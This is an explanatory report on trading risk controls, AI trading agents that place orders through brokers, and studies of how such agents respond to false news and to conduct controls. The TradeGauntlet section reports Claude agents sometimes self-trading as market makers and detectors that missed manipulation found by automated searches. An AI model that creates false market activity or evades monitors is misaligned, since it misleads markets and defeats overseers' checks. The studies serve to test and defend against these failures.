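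In 2012 the industry group wanted limits that every broker would have to use, but NYSE's list of controls describes all of those for stocks as optional. Brokers can therefore leave them off, and those that use them cannot treat them as proof of compliance with the market access rule, because Rule 7.19 states that they were not designed for that purpose.

Nasdaq gained approval in 2015 for an optional kill switch on its options market, but by 2021 it was removing the part that withdrew market makers' quotes. No market maker had used that part that year, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). Market makers still needed to pull quotes in bulk, but they preferred to send the command through the connection they already used for quoting. Nasdaq kept two mandatory safeguards that work without a command. One removes a market maker's quotes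 when its trading passes limits the market maker has set, and the other does so when its connection fails.

### Stopping a firm halfway through a hedge

A kill switch can create risk by stopping a firm partway through a hedge. Suppose a trading firm buys $20 million of an exchange-traded fund and starts selling the stocks the fund holds to protect itself against a fall in the market. If the switch stops the firm after it has sold $8 million, the other $12 million is unprotected, and a 1% fall in the market would cost the firm $120,000.

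The futures industry's trade association raised this danger in a letter to the CFTC and argued that a switch should check each order and let through those that reduce a position (FIA, 2013). An exchange would find that difficult. If the firm in the example had bought the fund elsewhere, its remaining sales would look to the exchange like new short positions. A broker or the firm itself is better placed to make exceptions. The New York exchange's block allows only cancellations, but a firm can give each program its own identifier, block the faulty one and finish the hedge through another.

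A kill switch can also stop customers who did nothing wrong, because several may share one broker's connection to an exchange, and cutting it stops them all. FIA therefore wanted the broker to handle such cases. Markets Media reported that the trading firm Citadel saw more advantage in central control, because exchanges can watch a very large number of firms at once.

FIA also recommended that clearing firms contact a customer at set points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its limit, before using a kill switch. Staff could still act alone in an emergency. Contacting the customer first reduces the chance of interrupting a sound hedge, and it costs little when a position grows over hours. In a failure like Knight's, which added an average of $2.5 million a second to its positions, a long telephone call would cost far more than interrupting most hedges.

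FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) still calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests that it may be redundant where all the other controls are adequate. That is true by definition, but firms often learn that a control was inadequate only when it fails. FIA allows for this by recommending that trading firms build switches into their systems and that no trader be able to undo a switch the broker has pressed.

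If a trader's network goes down, a kill switch's command to cancel orders may never reach the exchange. Many exchanges therefore offer "cancel on disconnect", which removes a firm's orders when its connection drops. FIA wants this to be optional too, because the cancelled orders might have been half of a hedge. FIA also says that limits on the number of messages a firm can send should never block a cancellation.

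### Testing and releasing new code

The roundtable's morning panel discussed how to keep faulty code from reaching the market. Panelists said nobody can know for certain how much testing is enough, so a firm should decide by asking what an error could cost. They preferred a firm's own quality assurance team to outside testers, who would need a long time to learn the business. They also said the large number of order types made trading software complicated and prone to error. Most of the panelists worked for firms that would have had to pay for outside testers, but their concern about how long those testers would need to learn the business is reasonable.

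FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (March 2015) recommends that firms test trading programs before using them, track changes to the code, watch new programs closely after release, and be able to disable them quickly. The notice is guidance, so firms can choose other methods. But brokers already had a duty to supervise their business, and inspectors can compare their practices with the notice.

The European Union made similar practices compulsory from January 2018. Its technical standard, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. It takes a new program through several stages:

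1. The firm tests the program away from the live market, including its behaviour in stressed conditions.
2. The firm checks that the program exchanges messages correctly with each trading venue's system.
3. A person chosen by senior management approves the release.
4. The firm releases the program with caps on the number of securities, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the venues it uses.
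5. The firm reviews its systems every year and tests them with twice the heaviest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months.

The caps in the fourth stage limit the damage from bugs that tests miss. Suppose a firm lets a new program send at most 20 orders a minute, each worth no more than $5,000. If the program gets stuck in a loop, it can trade at most $100,000 in one minute and $500,000 in five, which gives a person time to notice and stop it.

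Each test misses some faults. A program can exchange messages correctly with a venue and still send orders that make no sense, and a test with heavy traffic checks whether the system can handle the load but not whether its decisions are right. Knight had passed the New York exchange's tests months before its failure. RTS 6 requires a manager's approval for substantial updates as well as new programs, but approval helps only if somebody confirms that the approved version is running on every server.

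RTS 6 also requires each firm to have its own kill switch, which must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's open orders on every venue. According to the EU's markets regulator, a firm with separate systems for shares, bonds and futures need not connect them all to a single button, as long as it can cancel the orders (ESMA, 2017). The European requirement goes further than the American exchanges' kill switches, which are optional and each cover one exchange or exchange group.

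### Who answers for the code

Since 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a US broker who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm for trading shares to pass an exam and register as a securities trader. Traders already had to do this, but the programmers whose software made the same trades did not. The requirement, which FINRA announced in Regulatory Notice 16-21 in June 2016, also applies to anyone who supervises the programmers' work from day to day.

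FINRA's registration rule excludes systems that only send a whole order to a single market. It also excludes tools that produce trading ideas but cannot turn them into orders, as The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA registration requirement for algo traders* explains. A router that splits orders, such as SMARS, would probably count as an algorithm. The technician who copied its finished code to the servers would probably not have had to register.

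Registration gives FINRA a named person to question and, if necessary, bar from the industry. It also makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance of the rules on manipulation or short selling. It does less for software quality, since the exam covers trading rules and not programming. The best argument for the rule is that it deters misconduct, but Knight was ruined by mistakes.

### The exchanges' own systems

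Exchanges have expensive failures too. In March 2012, the exchange operator BATS withdrew its own share offering after a software fault that also briefly cut Apple's share price by 9%. Two months later, an error at Nasdaq delayed the start of trading in Facebook, and some investors who could not tell whether they had bought shares sent their orders again. According to the Chicago Fed, the bank UBS reportedly lost more than $350 million and Knight lost $35.4 million.

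The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in November 2014. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the firms that combine exchanges' public data, and alternative trading systems above certain volumes. They must plan for enough capacity, test system changes, review their systems every year and rehearse emergencies with their members. They must tell the SEC about significant failures immediately and send a written report within a day. Their backup plans must aim to restore the most critical systems within two hours and trading by the next business day.

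The regulation cannot prevent every failure. In January 2023, a manual error involving the New York Stock Exchange's backup system stopped the opening auctions in more than 250 securities. But its reporting requirement lets the SEC see small faults before they become large ones, which it cannot easily do at brokers.

Regulation SCI does not cover brokers' ordinary trading systems, even if a broker handles more shares than some exchanges do, so it would not have covered Knight's router. The SEC proposed adding the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. There is a reasonable argument for leaving brokers out, since customers can switch to another one, as Knight's did the next day, and the market access rule already applies to them. That argument is weaker for software testing, because the market access rule covers it only through the general duty to have reasonable controls,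 while Regulation SCI explicitly requires a testing programme.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The market access rule does not cover ordinary futures. By 2015 more than 70% of futures trading was automated, according to the CFTC's *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (2015). That November, the CFTC voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT).

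The CFTC's Reg AT proposal would have required testing and monitoring of trading programs, as well as risk controls at the trading firm, its clearing broker and the exchange. Firms that traded their own money through direct connections to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC. They and other registered firms that used algorithms would have had to keep their source code in a repository that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

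Massad argued that the controls largely matched what good firms already did, and that the CFTC had avoided setting the levels of any limits. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted to publish the proposal but called parts of it "window dressing" because they matched existing practice, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC proposes rules on automated trading* (2015). He also thought the definition of algorithmic trading was broad enough to cover a simple spreadsheet, and that the paperwork would burden small firms most.

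The two men agreed on the facts but drew opposite conclusions. Requiring a control that most firms already have costs those firms little and extends it to the firms that don't. But the firms that already have it may still have to prove that they do, which can be expensive even when the control itself is not.

Other objections concerned who would have to register. Grain and gas industry associations said that companies that had built direct connections to hedge their own costs should not face the same rules as trading firms, according to DSG's (2016) summary of the comment letters. Finextra's *FIA criticises scope of CFTC automated trading rules* reports that FIA suggested splitting the proposal into three so that each requirement could apply to the right firms.

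The code repository caused the most anger. A trading firm's code can be its most valuable property, and firms feared that a leak from a government database would expose it to competitors. They would also have had less chance to contest a request made without a subpoena. But a regulator investigating a disruption needs to know what the program was meant to do, and a firm might change or lose the code before investigators obtain it. Requiring firms to preserve every version would have met most of that need without giving the regulator's staff routine access.

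The CFTC narrowed the proposal in November 2016. It reduced the three levels of control to two and allowed access to code only when the commissioners approved a request, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US CFTC Issues Proposals to Automated Trading Regulations*. Only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average would have had to register. Giancarlo dissented from the 2–1 vote, writing in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that the "notorious" repository requirement undid any public good the rule might achieve.

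Giancarlo became chairman the following year, and by October 2018 the CFTC had abandoned the original version. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* reports that the agency had received more than 160 comments, most of them opposed. In June 2020, under the next chairman, the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose a replacement, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020).

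The CFTC adopted the replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, that December. There are three, and all of them bind exchanges:

- An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must put every electronic order through pre-trade controls.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

This approach helps because an exchange's check applies to every firm and gives none a head start. Exchanges can also change their controls without waiting for a new regulation. But the CFTC gave up a direct way to inspect trading firms, as well as the list of them that registration would have produced. It now relies more on exchanges, which want these firms' trading fees, to police them.

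### Did good practice spread without rules?

Trading firms defend their preference for broad principles partly by claiming that they had improved their controls voluntarily. FIA published recommendations on market access in April 2010, and its group of proprietary trading firms published its own that November. In 2013 FIA surveyed 26 of those trading firms and nine clearing brokers. All 26 trading firms used some form of limit on order size, checks on incoming data and a brake on programs that trade repeatedly, and all nine brokers had a kill switch or another way to stop orders.

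FIA told the CFTC that its members had adopted these controls through their own business judgement, not because regulation required them to. This is largely fair for the trading firms, since the CFTC had no general rule requiring them to make such checks. It is less convincing for the clearing brokers, because the CFTC had strengthened their risk management duties in April 2012. The SEC had also proposed its market access rule three months before FIA's first recommendations, so many firms knew what regulators wanted.

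The survey is also weak evidence of how well the controls worked. Firms that join a trade association and answer its questions are probably more careful than average, and a firm with "some form" of limit may have set it very high. Many firms had told the Chicago Fed that they skipped checks on some strategies to save time, and such a firm could still truthfully tell FIA that it had checks.

Later surveys point the same way but are not conclusive. FIA (2019) compared its surveys from 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2018 and reported a "steady upward trend" in basic pre-trade controls and in voluntary adoption, but its presentation to a CFTC committee gave no percentages. Good practice spread, at least among established firms, before futures regulators required it of everyone. More firms had controls, but a survey cannot show whether they set them sensibly or left them on.

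People at every stage of trading told the Chicago Fed that they were looking to regulators to define good practice and check that firms followed it.

### Recent supervision in Britain and India

In August 2025, more than seven years after RTS 6 took effect, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how a group of proprietary trading firms complied with it. Some firms had gaps in their annual self-assessments, and some compliance teams lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. Surveillance for market abuse had not always kept up with a firm's growth. The gaps resemble those in American brokers' annual reviews and suggest that detailed rules don't by themselves produce a thorough review.

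India has focused on individual investors, who increasingly trade through programs connected to a broker's systems. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, made brokers responsible for these programs and required companies that sell them to register with the exchanges. Each automated order must carry an identifier, so an exchange can trace a faulty program and use a kill switch on it without cutting off others who share the connection.

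Investors who write their own programs need to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second on an exchange. This threshold spares hobbyists most of the paperwork, but a program within the limit could still send 27,000 orders in 45 minutes, the length of time Knight's router ran. The broker's limits on order size and total exposure still have to stop such a program if it malfunctions.

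## AI agents that place their own trades

An AI trading agent uses a large language model to decide on trades and places them through a brokerage account. An ordinary trading program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, but an agent takes instructions in plain English, reads news and prices, and works out which orders to place, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Some US brokers opened their platforms to customers' agents in 2026.

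### From a chat message to an order

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. A customer links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software, then opens and funds a separate account for it. The agent can trade only in that account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

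The agent acts by calling tools, which are commands that Robinhood's server accepts. Suppose a customer writes, "Buy $100 of this stock whenever it falls 2% in a day." The agent calls one tool to get the current price and previous close, then calculates the change. If the stock has fallen far enough, the agent can call a second tool to simulate the order and a third to place it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten such tools. At first, agents could trade only shares and could not sell short. Finder, a comparison site, says Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency.

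The simulation returns warnings about the order to the agent, so a customer who has told the agent to trade without asking may never see them. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade and lets them disconnect the agent with one tap, which works as a simple kill switch for someone who is watching.

Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these outside agents. It makes customers responsible for reviewing their agents' activity and for any losses from the agents' decisions.

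### Agents inside the app

Connecting an outside agent takes some technical skill. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a version built into its own app, in which the customer names an agent, chooses a language model and describes a strategy. The agent still has its own account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but can turn that setting off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which repeats an instruction around the clock. Loops would give customers a reason to turn approvals off, because overnight orders would otherwise have to wait until the customer woke up.

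By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. A tool use can be a price check, and most of them were probably not orders, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes them as 30 million transactions.

Roberts also reports that the brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let users connect agents. Robinhood is offering one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of the year. That may lead many customers to choose the same model, which matters if agents with the same model tend to make the same trades.

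### What the broker's checks can catch

Robinhood's disclaimer concerns the agent's decisions, but the resulting orders still go through a broker. The market access rule has no exception for orders chosen by an AI agent, so the broker with market access must apply pre-trade checks to them as it would to any other orders.

That broker may be a wholesaler that received the order from the customer's own broker. If the wholesaler fills the order itself instead of sending it to an exchange, the rule does not require a check.

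The account balance is another limit, and often a much tighter one. An agent with $5,000 to spend cannot build up billions of dollars in positions the way Knight's router did.

| What the agent does | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Orders 10,000 shares instead of 100 | The account balance or a limit on order size |
| Offers $2,000 for a $2 share | A comparison with the market price |
| Sends the same order again and again | A test for duplicates, a limit on orders per second or the account balance |
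| Puts the whole account into one stock because of a false report | None of the usual pre-trade controls |
| Sells at the same time as thousands of other agents | No limit on a single account, though the exchange's price bands may slow the fall |

In the fourth case, the trade is a bad one, but the price is current, the customer can afford the shares and the agent has permission to trade. Brokers have always let customers make such trades. But when an agent places the trade, the customer may not have chosen it or even known about it.

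In the last case, each order may be small and reasonable. All 150,000 agent accounts at a broker could sell the same stock, but the market access rule sets credit thresholds for each customer and does not require a limit on their combined trading.

### Questions to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published the letter. The main questions were:

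- Had the SEC consulted brokers and AI companies about the launch, or formally approved any of it?
- Does it require or recommend safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, approval of trades, and logs?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability does the developer bear?
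- Must an agent act in its user's best interest?
- Has the SEC studied whether similar agents could trade as a herd, or act on rumours, invented facts or prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads)?
- Does Congress need to pass new laws?

Existing rules answer some of these questions. For example, a broker's duties under the market access rule stay the same when a customer uses an agent. The questions about developers are harder because, as the lawmakers noted, AI companies have so far worked largely outside securities regulation.

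According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice and that a customer who follows one might as well have asked the internet or a friend. This comparison is reasonable for an outside agent that the customer chose and connected, but weaker for an agent inside Robinhood's own app, where Robinhood selects the available models and supplies market data. Both kinds of agent can also place trades, which a friend giving a stock tip cannot do.

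The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 13 August post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reported finding no public reply. The SEC may have answered privately or later, so this is only weak evidence that it ignored the letter.

### What FINRA advises

FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. The 2026 edition of FINRA's annual oversight report has a new section on generative AI. *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, a lawyer's summary by Deschamps Marquis, lists two of the dangers FINRA sees in agents: they may go beyond what the user intended or disclose sensitive information.

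FINRA suggests that firms consider four kinds of protection: limits on what an agent can access, logs of its actions, human oversight, and guardrails that restrict what it can do. Robinhood's product has a version of each. The agent can trade in only one account, the app shows its activity, the customer can require approval for trades, and the account balance caps what it can spend. But Robinhood's version relies on the customer to oversee the agent, while FINRA is referring to oversight by the firm.

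FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that its observations create no new requirements and that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The observations concern brokers' own use of AI, so they fit an agent that a broker provides better than one that a customer brings from outside. FINRA's advice is therefore least clear for customers' outside agents, which Robinhood says it does not supervise.

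Many professional firms do not seem ready either. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no working governance framework for AI agents. The poll was open to anyone interested on LinkedIn, so the percentage is unreliable. In regulatory filings, which are better evidence, only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on governing it.

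### How three models reacted to false news

Agents can trade as a herd without communicating. If many of them use the same model and read the same news, they may all decide to sell within minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, and tests how this could happen.

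Wang and Saxena first rated 15 trading agents described in research papers. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond, even though one popular design, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. None of the agents checked both where a news report came from and whether a second source confirmed it. Seven of the 15 had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

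These were research prototypes, and none of the published code could send an order to a broker. The missing limits become dangerous when someone connects such a design to a real account, though the broker's own checks would still apply. The finer ratings are also uncertain, since a language model's parallel assessment differed from the human one on 53% of judgements.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every description the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Half the descriptions included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

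DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of the whole position. Without the report, the models differed more. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

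The models also received versions of four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold in response to a fake company press release from 2000. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two other hoaxes, usually with the explanation that the news needed confirmation. Gemini fell for one old hoax much less often in its original wording than with a single name changed. It had apparently memorized the original, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

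### Why a few hundred agents caused a crash

To see what such decisions would do to a price, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. In each second,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

where λ is how far one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as prices become more volatile, because real markets get thinner in a crisis. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

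When others sell at a steady rate, the price stops falling once the value traders buy as fast as the others sell. That happens when

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced an average fall of 2.6%.

Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also own 120,000 shares. But each agent makes a decision every four minutes, so after a false report they all sell within four minutes, at 500 shares a second. The formula gives a fall of $6.25, and the simulated fall averaged 9.6%. The two probably differ because each agent sells everything in one order and the market thins as the price drops.

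Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the false report, DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

Agents could also worsen a crash they did not start. The researchers simulated a large sale like the one in May 2010, which alone lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3% because the agents sold once they were losing money. With Gemini agents it fell 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference.

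### Halts and limits outside the model

The study tested three controls that do not rely on the model's judgement:

- A halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- A news check prevents agents from acting on a report until a second source confirms it.

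It also tested the US exchanges' price bands and five-minute pauses. These are the average largest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | False report | Ordinary large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange bands and pauses | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
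| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause was not triggered in any of 300 runs with a false report. The agents sold over about four minutes, and the price bands follow the average price of the previous five minutes, so the bands fell along with the price. In the runs with a crash like the one in 2010, the price fell faster and trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

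The result for the false report may slightly understate how well the real bands would work. In the simulation, the bands follow the average continuously. Real bands move in steps, so they lag further behind a falling price and are easier to hit.

The halt worked well against all three shocks because it reacted to the first sharp fall, before most of the agents had sold. It also interrupted normal trading, stopping it an average of 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Real prices jump more often than the simulated noise does, so a real halt with the same setting would probably cause more false alarms.

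A loss limit can make a crash much worse if it sells the agent's shares instead of stopping the agent. When Wang and Saxena tried this with the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. During the 2010 crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading to break a similar chain of sales.

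Brokers could run both the halt and the hard limits without reading anything the model writes, because they already see the necessary prices and positions. A broker could apply the halt only to its customers' agent accounts and let people keep trading by hand.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the assumptions. Each simulated agent has $30,000 in the same stock. If the average were $3,000, it would take roughly ten times as many agents to sell the same number of shares.

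The simulated market is also thin, like the market for a small company's stock. In a market ten times deeper, 2,000 agents caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, and 3,000 caused one in nearly all. The researchers point out that 1,500 agents were enough to crash a market five times deeper than their basic one, and that this would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But those 1,500 customers would all have to own the same stock and use models that make the same decision. With positions of $3,000, it would take about 15,000 customers, or a tenth of the accounts.

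Timing also affected the crashes. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, a false report led 400 agents to crash the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. When agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the crash resembling that of 2010 deepened to 35.9%.

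The simulated agents trade without customers' approval, but Robinhood's in-app agents need it by default. That requirement would spread out the sales and give some customers a chance to doubt the news. The three models tested also differ from those Roberts saw in Robinhood's app, and Luna's cautious responses to two of the hoaxes show how much the choice of model can matter.

The study also does not compare the models with people. The fake press release from 2000 cut a company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, long before language models could trade. Agents might be no easier to fool than the investors they replace, but investors who read the news at different times and disagree about it are less likely to sell all at once.

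The study is good evidence that similar agents can turn a small shock into a crash and that simple rules outside the model can prevent it, but it is a poor guide to how many agents a real market could absorb. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a crash in every run under 14 of the 15 variations the researchers tried, and the halt and hard limits together kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

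### Testing agents against trading rules

Brokers must also stop orders that break market conduct rules. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated order book to measure how well controls block such orders and how much they hinder an agent doing a legitimate job. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Their task was either to buy a set amount cheaply or to act as market makers.

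The agents traded under two kinds of control. Gates could reject an order before it reached the order book, and detectors looked for suspicious patterns afterwards. One gate checked each order on its own, and a stricter version also capped the total size of the agent's open orders on each side of the book.

Neither model triggered an alert when its task was to buy. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves when a new order matched one of their own still in the order book. Such trades can create a false impression of activity. With no gate and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder cut that to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate. The reminder reduced Haiku's legitimate trading with no measurable benefit.

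The gates eliminated these alerts by rejecting the orders that would have triggered the detector. As Nandi and colleagues point out, an agent with no alerts may still be trying to break the rule. A broker that wants to know how its customers' agents behave therefore has to record rejected orders as well as completed trades.

The stricter gate also reduced Sonnet's successful market making by about 15%. It rejected 89 orders, 63 of them because Sonnet was quoting at too many different prices rather than because of self-trading or the cap on total size. Market makers often have good reason to quote at many prices.

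The researchers also found manipulative trading that the detectors missed by using automated searches to look for it. A detector trained on normal trading caught all 2,400 of the sessions they tested from these searches. But it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions, which a broker relying on it would have to investigate.

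## What the trading history shows about competition and AI autonomy

Writers on AI risk often cite automated trading because it is one of the few fields where machines already act much faster than people can follow. Most of them cite the flash crash of 2010, but they use it to support different arguments, some of which fit the history better than others.

### What writers on AI take from trading

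In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the flash crash as a feedback loop in which each program's trades changed the prices that the others reacted to. They argue that competition forces firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so people struggle to react when something goes wrong. They accept later findings that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their main worry for the future is that a handful of AI models could control a vast number of agents, which would then all buy or sell together. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents traded together in this way after a false news report.

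Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for a "gradual loss of control", in which society slowly comes to depend on AI until some event causes a catastrophe. Trading firms had spent years automating before the market collapsed in minutes. Chin concedes that nobody died in the crash and that humans lost no autonomy. The comparison is also weak because in Chin's main scenario AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic needs, whereas the crash was a brief fall in share prices. People also kept control of the market, since staff decided when to restart their firms' systems and exchanges cancelled the worst trades.

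Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, focuses more on the speed race. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces may have to automate to keep up with faster opponents even if they would rather not, as trading firms did. He fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it. His book *Army of None* also retells Knight's failure, and a review by AI and Faith draws the parallel that trading and combat both involve fast contests between adversaries in settings that nobody controls. But Knight's router malfunctioned without any adversary's involvement, so its failure is a better analogy for one weapon that keeps firing when it should stop than for two weapons that keep triggering each other.

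Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the broadest argument about competition and relies on trading the least, mentioning it only in passing as something companies already use AI for. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicts that companies will check an AI's work carefully at first, drop the checks after months or years without a mistake, and then give it open-ended tasks, because companies that don't will lose to rivals that do.

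Hendrycks and two colleagues also wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which uses the flash crash to illustrate a flash war. It says that algorithms turned "ordinary market fluctuations" into a financial catastrophe. That overstates the case, because the market was already short of buyers and most prices recovered within half an hour. The *Overview* takes its examples of companies that competed at the expense of safety from other industries. Ford rushed to develop the Pinto on a planned 25-month schedule, and the car's fuel tank could explode in a collision. Boeing hurried to match Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases resemble Knight's rush to meet a launch date more than the race to trade microseconds faster.

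Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more hopeful lesson in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (which has no connection with Knight Capital). They briefly mention the flash crash as a case in which a dangerous new use of automation led to new limits. They argue more broadly that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, have competed by neglecting safety, and that these races ended once regulation made the companies pay for the harm. Their analysis excludes military AI, so they do not directly disagree with Scharre.

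### Does competition force people to hand over decisions?

A simple model shows when a business can afford to have a person review a machine's decisions. Let p be the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake, L the loss the business would suffer from that mistake, w the cost of the reviewer's time, and d the value lost by waiting. The review pays for itself if

p × L > w + d

A typical race on the London Stock Exchange is worth about £2 and ends long before a person could press a button. A firm that waits for human review therefore gains nothing, just as if it had not entered the race.

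Suppose a company uses an AI agent to draft contracts. One draft in 50 contains a mistake that would cost the company $20,000, and a lawyer would catch it, so review saves an average of $400 a draft. If the lawyer's time costs $150 and the client is happy to wait a day, the company gains $250 a draft by keeping the review, while a rival that skips it will deliver sooner but lose money.

Two changes could reverse this result without any race for speed:

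- The AI improves, and only one draft in 500 contains the mistake. The review then saves $40 and still costs $150.
- The company's customers bear three-quarters of each loss. The review then saves the company only $100 a draft, although it still prevents $400 of harm.

After the first change, dropping the review is sensible if the company has estimated the risk correctly. The risk is hard to estimate when mistakes are rare and very large, because a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. After the second change, competition rewards a decision that makes society as a whole worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can end this kind of race by making the company bear the full loss.

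The trading history is strong evidence about the effects of delay, but weaker evidence that competition forces automation everywhere, since large investors would probably have moved their orders to software anyway.

Where customers care about quality or trust, competition can favour caution. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was still competing despite what Narayanan and Kapoor call an aggressive approach. The example also depends on a regulator that could take away a licence. Still, trust mattered even in trading, and several of Knight's largest customers sent their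 orders elsewhere the day after its failure.

People may also give up control when they face no competition. A Robinhood customer might turn off trade approvals to avoid being woken at night. Others keep the power to intervene but don't use it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2003 case in which an American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human approval of every action to fail in most settings, either because the person becomes a rubber stamp or because a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits. Something similar happened in trading, where firms gave up human approval of each order and the SEC later made automatic checks compulsory.

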